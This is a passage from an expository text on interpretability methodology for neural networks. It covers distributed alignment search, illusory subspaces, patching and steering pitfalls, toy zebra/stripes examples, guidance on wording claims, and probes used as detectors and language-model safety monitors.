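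Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both don't. The hypothesised algorithm first checks whether each pair matches. The best learned subspaces scored 1.00, compared with at most 0.73 for groups of individual activations, though these scores were measured on the same examples used for fitting.

A search this flexible can find effects even in a network that computes nothing useful. In untrained networks that did the task no better than chance, the score rose above chance once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a stronger result, that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the search uses unrestricted nonlinear maps instead of rotations. The paper therefore uses only linear subspaces and counts only the effect beyond that of random subspaces.

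Learned subspaces can also be very large. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the subspace for the carry in column arithmetic took up 2,137 of a layer's 4,096 dimensions. Swapping that many dimensions is much closer to copying the whole state than to patching along a probe's direction.

### A subspace that controls the answer but holds something else

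A subspace can score perfectly and still not represent the concept the analyst named. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace for whether the first word implies the second scored 1.00. But a second search inside that subspace split it into one part for each word's identity, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace encoded the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. In the network that compared pairs of objects, the same check scored about 0.51, which is chance, so the subspace in that network did represent whether the objects matched.

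*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports a more serious mismatch in three language models that judged whether arithmetic statements were correct. It used DAS to find an "arithmetic truth" subspace that could steer wrong answers towards right ones. On held-out examples, a probe fitted to this subspace predicted the model's own answer perfectly but the truth no better than chance. The subspace therefore encoded what the model was about to answer.

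This can happen easily when there are only two possible answers, because flipping a wrong answer always makes it right. If a model wrongly accepts 17 + 25 = 43, any change that makes it reject the statement looks like a correction. The probes could separate truth from prediction only because the two were roughly unrelated in the held-out examples. If the model had nearly always been right, a probe that detected the model's answer would also have predicted the truth. Showing that a subspace represents truth therefore requires many examples that the model gets wrong. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* draws the same distinction for models that judge code, where swapping a subspace can show that it controls the verdict but not that the verdict is right.

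### The dispute over dormant pathways

A patch can also produce its effect through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is their sum weighted by (0, 2, 1). Only the third activation carries the signal. The first has a weight of 0, so it can't affect the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so they call it *dormant*.

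Suppose the base has $x = 1$ and the source has $x = 5$. Copying the first or second activation alone does not change the output. But patching along the direction halfway between them, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The first activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch writes part of that difference into the dormant second activation.

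Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 on the earlier task, where the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names. One search covered the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8, which processes each token separately and which earlier work had found unimportant for this task. The next weights discard at least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 dimensions, so those dimensions can't affect the output. The other search covered the *residual stream*, the running sum of all layers' outputs. The table gives the percentage of the logit margin between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. At 100 percent, the average margin is zero.

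| What they copied | Margin removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The part of it that can affect the output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The part of it that can affect the output | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that the next weights discard, as we would expect if the patch activated a dormant pathway. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine representation of name order.

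Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion", arguing that a genuine direction can fail the same test. For example, in the three-activation network, the part of the third activation's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it keeps only 20 percent of the effect.

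This figure depends on the vector's length. Rescaling the vector to length 1 restores the full effect, changing the output by 0.8/0.2 = 4, from 1 to 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their point. The misleading direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because this network has a single output and only one direction, (0, 2, 1), survives the test. The test therefore can't distinguish a genuine direction from a misleading one in the toy network, as Wu and colleagues suspected, though for a different reason. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where up to 768 dimensions of the MLP can affect the output.

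Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets over 90 percent of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the network usually contribute to an answer, so removing nearly half the margin by changing one part is a large effect. A further experiment, on recalling facts, fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that this may only have found a direction that produces the source's answer. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), now with Geiger as a coauthor, say that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

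A pathway that becomes active only under a patch is not evidence that the network uses the concept on ordinary inputs. Copying everything the MLP computed on the other sentence did not move the answer towards the wrong name at all, which is the best evidence against the claim that the network uses the MLP direction on ordinary inputs.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalise this comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?*. For small changes, the effect of copying a whole state is the dot product of the gradient and the difference between the two states. If we split that difference into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose the difference is (1, 1) and the gradient is (3, −2). Copying both activations changes the logit by 1, but copying only the first changes it by 3. A part can have a larger effect than the whole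 only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction. Assuming the effects add, the rest of GPT-2's MLP state must have shifted the margin by roughly 55 percentage points in the opposite direction.

DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. For film reviews in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, the learned effect came close to that target across 14 models, so most of the excess came from the usual objective. Inside the networks, that objective also produced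 effects in places where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

An excess can occur even when the network uses the part, since real networks contain components that oppose one another. Copying a whole token can also understate its role if another token holds the same information. But a larger learned effect is not stronger evidence of use, just as a steering vector's success does not show what the vector represents. An analyst who reports a learned subspace should give its effect on held-out pairs alongside the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. They should also check that the patched activations resemble those the network produces on real inputs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds a term to the training objective that keeps patched activations closer to those produced on real inputs.

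## Reaching a verdict when the tests disagree

Different tests can give opposite answers about whether a network uses a concept. We can see why in a network small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for body shape and one for stripes. Each is 1 if the photograph has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The zebra logit is 4 × shape, so the network doesn't use stripes.

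### Tests that agree because they share a direction

An analyst uses zebra images, with activations (1, 1), as positive examples of stripes, and plain images without an animal, with activations (0, 0), as negatives. A probe separates them perfectly. The difference of means is (1, 1), which is (1, 1)/1.41 at unit length. The gradient of the logit is (4, 0), so the directional derivative is 4/1.41 = 2.83 for every zebra, and the TCAV score is 1. Erasing the direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which lowers a zebra's logit from 4 to 0. Patching along the direction from a plain image also lowers the logit to 0.

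Painting out only the stripes gives (1, 0), and the logit stays at 4. This result is correct, and the other tests are misleading because they all used a direction that represents shape as much as stripes. Any intervention on a confounded direction is confounded too, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence. Comparing the effect with that of copying the whole state can expose an exaggerated effect, but it doesn't help here because copying both activations also takes the logit from 4 to 0.

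An easier check would have revealed the error. Plain images project to 0 on this direction, and zebras project to 1.41. A brown horse, (1, 0), and a striped curtain, (0, 1), both project to 0.71, so the projection can't be used to distinguish them.

Suppose the analyst balances the examples so that all four combinations of shape and stripes are equally common. The striped images average (0.5, 1) and the others (0.5, 0), which makes the direction (0, 1). The logit's derivative along this direction is 0. Erasing the direction turns a zebra into (1, 0) and leaves the logit at 4. Stripes are still perfectly detectable, and every test of use now gives the same result as the painted-out photograph.

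### When either feature is enough

Suppose instead that the logit is 4 × min(1, shape + stripes), so either feature alone gives the full 4. On a zebra, the derivative along the balanced direction (0, 1) is 0, because shape + stripes is 2, which is above the cap of 1. Painting out the stripes also changes nothing, since the shape alone still gives 4. Both results are the same as for the network that ignores stripes.

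But in an image without the shape, stripes raise the logit from 0 to 4. If 90 percent of the images have the shape, the causal concept effect, which averages over all of them, is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Because stripes are redundant in most of the images, an analyst could easily dismiss their effect as negligible, and one who tested only zebras would find no effect at all.

Removing the shape from a zebra also changes nothing, so testing one feature at a time would suggest that the network uses neither. Removing both lowers the logit to 0. Philosophers call this situation *overdetermination*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

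A third network needs both features, with a logit of 4 × max(0, shape + stripes − 1). The table compares the three.

| Image | Stripes unused | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped curtain (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Brown horse (1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Zebra (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three networks give the same logits for zebras and plain images, but two edits distinguish them. Painting out a zebra's stripes lowers the logit only in the third network, and adding stripes to a plain image raises it only in the second. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same asymmetry for patching. Copying activations from the plain run into the zebra run misses redundant stripes, and copying the other way misses stripes that work only together with the shape, so the analyst should test both directions.

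It is unclear how often large networks contain redundancy of this exact kind. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in large language models. He said the effects of several components more often add up in these models, so each remains visible. Backup components are better documented. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they compensated for about 70 percent of the loss, and note that the remaining 30 percent is usually still noticeable. But the visible effect can be much smaller, as when researchers removed three attention heads from GPT-2.

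### What each pattern of results suggests

| Results | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is detectable, but changing it in the input has no effect | The network doesn't use it; another feature makes it redundant; the edit failed; opposite effects cancel | Add the concept to inputs that lack it and the features it goes with; look at the effect on each input |
| Changing the concept in the input has an effect, but changing the activations along the direction has none | Wrong direction, layer or token; the concept takes up several dimensions; backup components; the edit changed something else | Copy a whole layer from the edited input, then smaller and smaller parts |
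| A probe fails, but changing the concept or copying activations has an effect | The layer represents the concept nonlinearly; the label is wrong; the probe had too few examples; the intervention changed something else | Relabel the concept; fit a nonlinear probe with a control task; repeat the intervention with the concept unchanged |
| Changing the activations along the direction has an effect, but changing the concept in the input has none | The direction is confounded; the intervention opened a dormant pathway; the edit failed | Refit the direction on balanced examples or edited pairs |
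| Only large steering has an effect | The activations no longer resemble real ones; the vector contains other features; the network responds only above a threshold | Plot the output against the steering strength and mark the range that real inputs cover |

In the first case, the analyst also needs a positive control before concluding that the network ignores the concept. If painting out the whole body doesn't lower the zebra logit either, the editing method is probably at fault.

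For the second pattern, the search starts with copying every token's activations at one layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this has exactly the same effect as replacing the input, provided that each layer reads only the one before it and the two inputs have matching tokens. If the whole-layer copy doesn't reproduce the effect of replacing the input, the code has a bug. If it does, the analyst copies single tokens next, then single directions, and notes where the effect disappears. In one of their examples, two film reviews differed in two words, and copying either word's activations at an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer.

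When the effect disappears at the last step, the network may represent the concept along more than one direction. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* may contain such a case, since a probe worked at some layers of the model BAGEL but intervening along a single direction had no effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly warns that an autoencoder may split one concept among several features, so removing one of them can understate the concept's role.

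The third pattern can arise even when the experiment is sound, because copying also moves information that a linear probe can't read. Huang and Chang found this with the object tokens in their vision transformer.

For the last pattern, suppose the logit is 4 × shape + 4 × max(0, stripes − 3), where the stripe activation is never above 1 on a real photograph. Adding 1 to a zebra's stripe activation does nothing. Adding 5 brings it to 6 and raises the logit from 4 to 16, although stripes never affect the logit on a real photograph. Large steering can also damage a language model's output as a whole. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) notes that steering works only in a narrow range of strengths before behaviour degrades. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features, they guarded against this by interpreting flipped answers only while the model still replied "True" or "False".

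Steering can also fail because of the vector rather than the network. On three of the four tasks in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, the steering vector pushed the model the wrong way at most layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that a vector worked better when the individual activation differences used to compute it pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated relative to their spread. The size of the gap between the positive and negative examples, taken alone, had no meaningful relationship with steering success across 50 behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025). The analyst can check in seconds whether the activation differences point in similar directions, before concluding anything from a failed attempt to steer.

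### Which tests to run first

The analyst should write down the claim before starting, because it determines which tests are necessary. The claim should specify the concept, the kind of input, the output and, if it concerns the network's internal workings, the layer. The tests below begin with those that take the least effort, so the analyst can stop as soon as the evidence supports the claim.

1. Fit a linear probe and compare it with an untrained network and a control task. This takes minutes once the labels exist, and it is enough for a claim about detectability.
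2. Edit about twenty inputs by hand, removing the concept from some and adding it to others. This takes an afternoon. A clear, consistent effect supports a claim about the concept in those inputs, and the analyst needs an image generator or a language model only to estimate the average effect over many more.
3. Fit a direction on balanced examples or edited pairs, check that the filter and the pattern give the same sign, and compute the derivatives at several layers. This takes minutes if the balanced examples exist, but collecting them can take much longer.
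4. Copy whole layers between runs, then tokens, then the direction, each time in both directions. This takes hours, and it is necessary for a claim about a particular representation.
5. Remove the concept together with its likely substitutes, and repeat the main results on new kinds of input. This is the most expensive step because the number of combinations grows quickly. It matters most for claims that the network needs the concept or doesn't use it.

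Editing inputs comes before the internal tests because it doesn't depend on a direction, so a confounded direction can't distort the result. It also shows whether there is an effect to trace. When a concept is hard to edit, such as a patient's age in an X-ray, the analyst can instead compare existing inputs that differ in that concept but match in other labelled respects. The analyst should then draw a weaker conclusion, because unlabelled differences remain.

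Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend testing large parts of the network before small ones. They suggest using pairs of inputs that differ very little to find the relevant parts, and a wide range of inputs to confirm them. A narrow set of inputs can easily hide redundancy, as in the zebra example.

The number of controls needed also depends on the claim, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* advises choosing them to suit it instead of working through a fixed checklist. For example, if steering towards stripes raises the logit for "leopard" as well as "zebra", the vector isn't specific to zebras, but its effect on the zebra logit is still real. For the strongest claims, which describe how a group of components produces a behaviour, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for four results: patching the components restores the behaviour, removing them destroys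 it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### How to word the conclusion

The wording should state what the analyst changed, on which inputs, and what happened to which output. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Result | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A probe beats its baselines on held-out photographs | "Stripes are linearly detectable at layer 4." | "Layer 4 computes stripes." |
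| A linear probe fails | "A linear probe did not detect stripes at layer 4." | "Layer 4 has no information about stripes." |
| The derivative along a balanced direction is positive | "A small step along this direction raises the zebra logit for 80 of 100 zebras." | "Stripes cause the label 'zebra'." |
| Painting out the stripes lowers the logit | "Removing the stripes from these 50 zebras lowered the zebra logit by 2.1 on average." | "The network needs stripes to recognise zebras." |
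| Painting out the stripes has no effect | "Removing the stripes had no measurable effect on zebras whose bodies were fully visible." | "The network ignores stripes." |
| Patching along the direction changes the logit | "Copying the value along this direction from plain photographs lowers the zebra logit." | "This is the network's mechanism for stripes." |
| Steering changes the logit | "Adding this vector raises the zebra logit." | "This vector represents stripes." |

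Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classified 185 claims from 50 papers and judged 53.5 percent of them to be worded more strongly than the method supports. A language model did most of the classifying under human supervision. When seven models repeated it from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34 to 66 percent, so the exact share is uncertain.

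The verb "encodes" is especially unclear. In their instructions to the models, Joshi and colleagues class "the model encodes X" as one of the strongest kinds of claim, but in the checklist at the end of the same paper they class it as a claim of mere association. Writers can avoid the problem by writing "is linearly detectable" when that is what they mean.

Joshi and colleagues also hold that claims about a single input, such as "this photograph would have had a lower logit without its stripes", require more than an ordinary intervention: they require a causal model that specifies what stays the same. This seems too strict for a deterministic network, because its own calculations are such a model. The analyst can run the edited photograph through the network and read off the logit. The analyst still doesn't know whether the edit changed only the stripes, or whether the result holds for other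 photographs.

A causal claim should also come with its main assumption and a result that would count against it, as Lin and Liu (2026) recommend in *Position*. For the painted-out stripes, the assumption is that the network didn't respond to marks left by the editing. The claim would fail if the logit fell just as much when the stripes were repainted exactly as they were. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for another 30 papers, but their coders read only the titles and abstracts, which can't show whether the main text has such a section.

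### When a probe is enough

An analyst who only wants to detect a concept doesn't need to know whether the network uses it. A hospital that wants to find X-rays showing a pacemaker can use a probe on a disease classifier's activations, even if the pacemaker has no effect on the classifier's diagnosis. Similarly, if a probe can predict patients' sex from stored activations, sharing those activations could compromise patients' privacy by revealing their sex.

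*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes from diagnostic tools into safety monitors for language models. These probes need little compute because they use activations the model has already computed while answering the user. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses such probes on the language model Llama-3.3-70B and combines them with more compute-intensive monitors to improve detection.

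*Detection Without Correction* (2026) shows that probes could detect signs that a language model was about to make something up, but steering along the probe's direction corrected none of the errors in any of the seven models tested. The probe can still be useful as a warning, because its signal is available before the model writes anything. Measures of the model's confidence in its output are simpler and were more accurate than the probe in every model with more than 410 million parameters, but they are available only once the model has begun to answer.

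A detector still has to work on the inputs it will be used on. The confounded direction (1, 1) detects stripes perfectly as long as they always come with a horse-shaped body, but it can't distinguish a striped curtain from a brown horse. Whoever runs such a detector should therefore test it on new inputs where features that usually occur together appear separately. If a probe on a disease classifier detects pacemakers and someone proposes retraining the classifier to stop it relying on them, the probe isn't enough to show that it does rely on them. The next step is to edit the pacemaker out of some X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changes.
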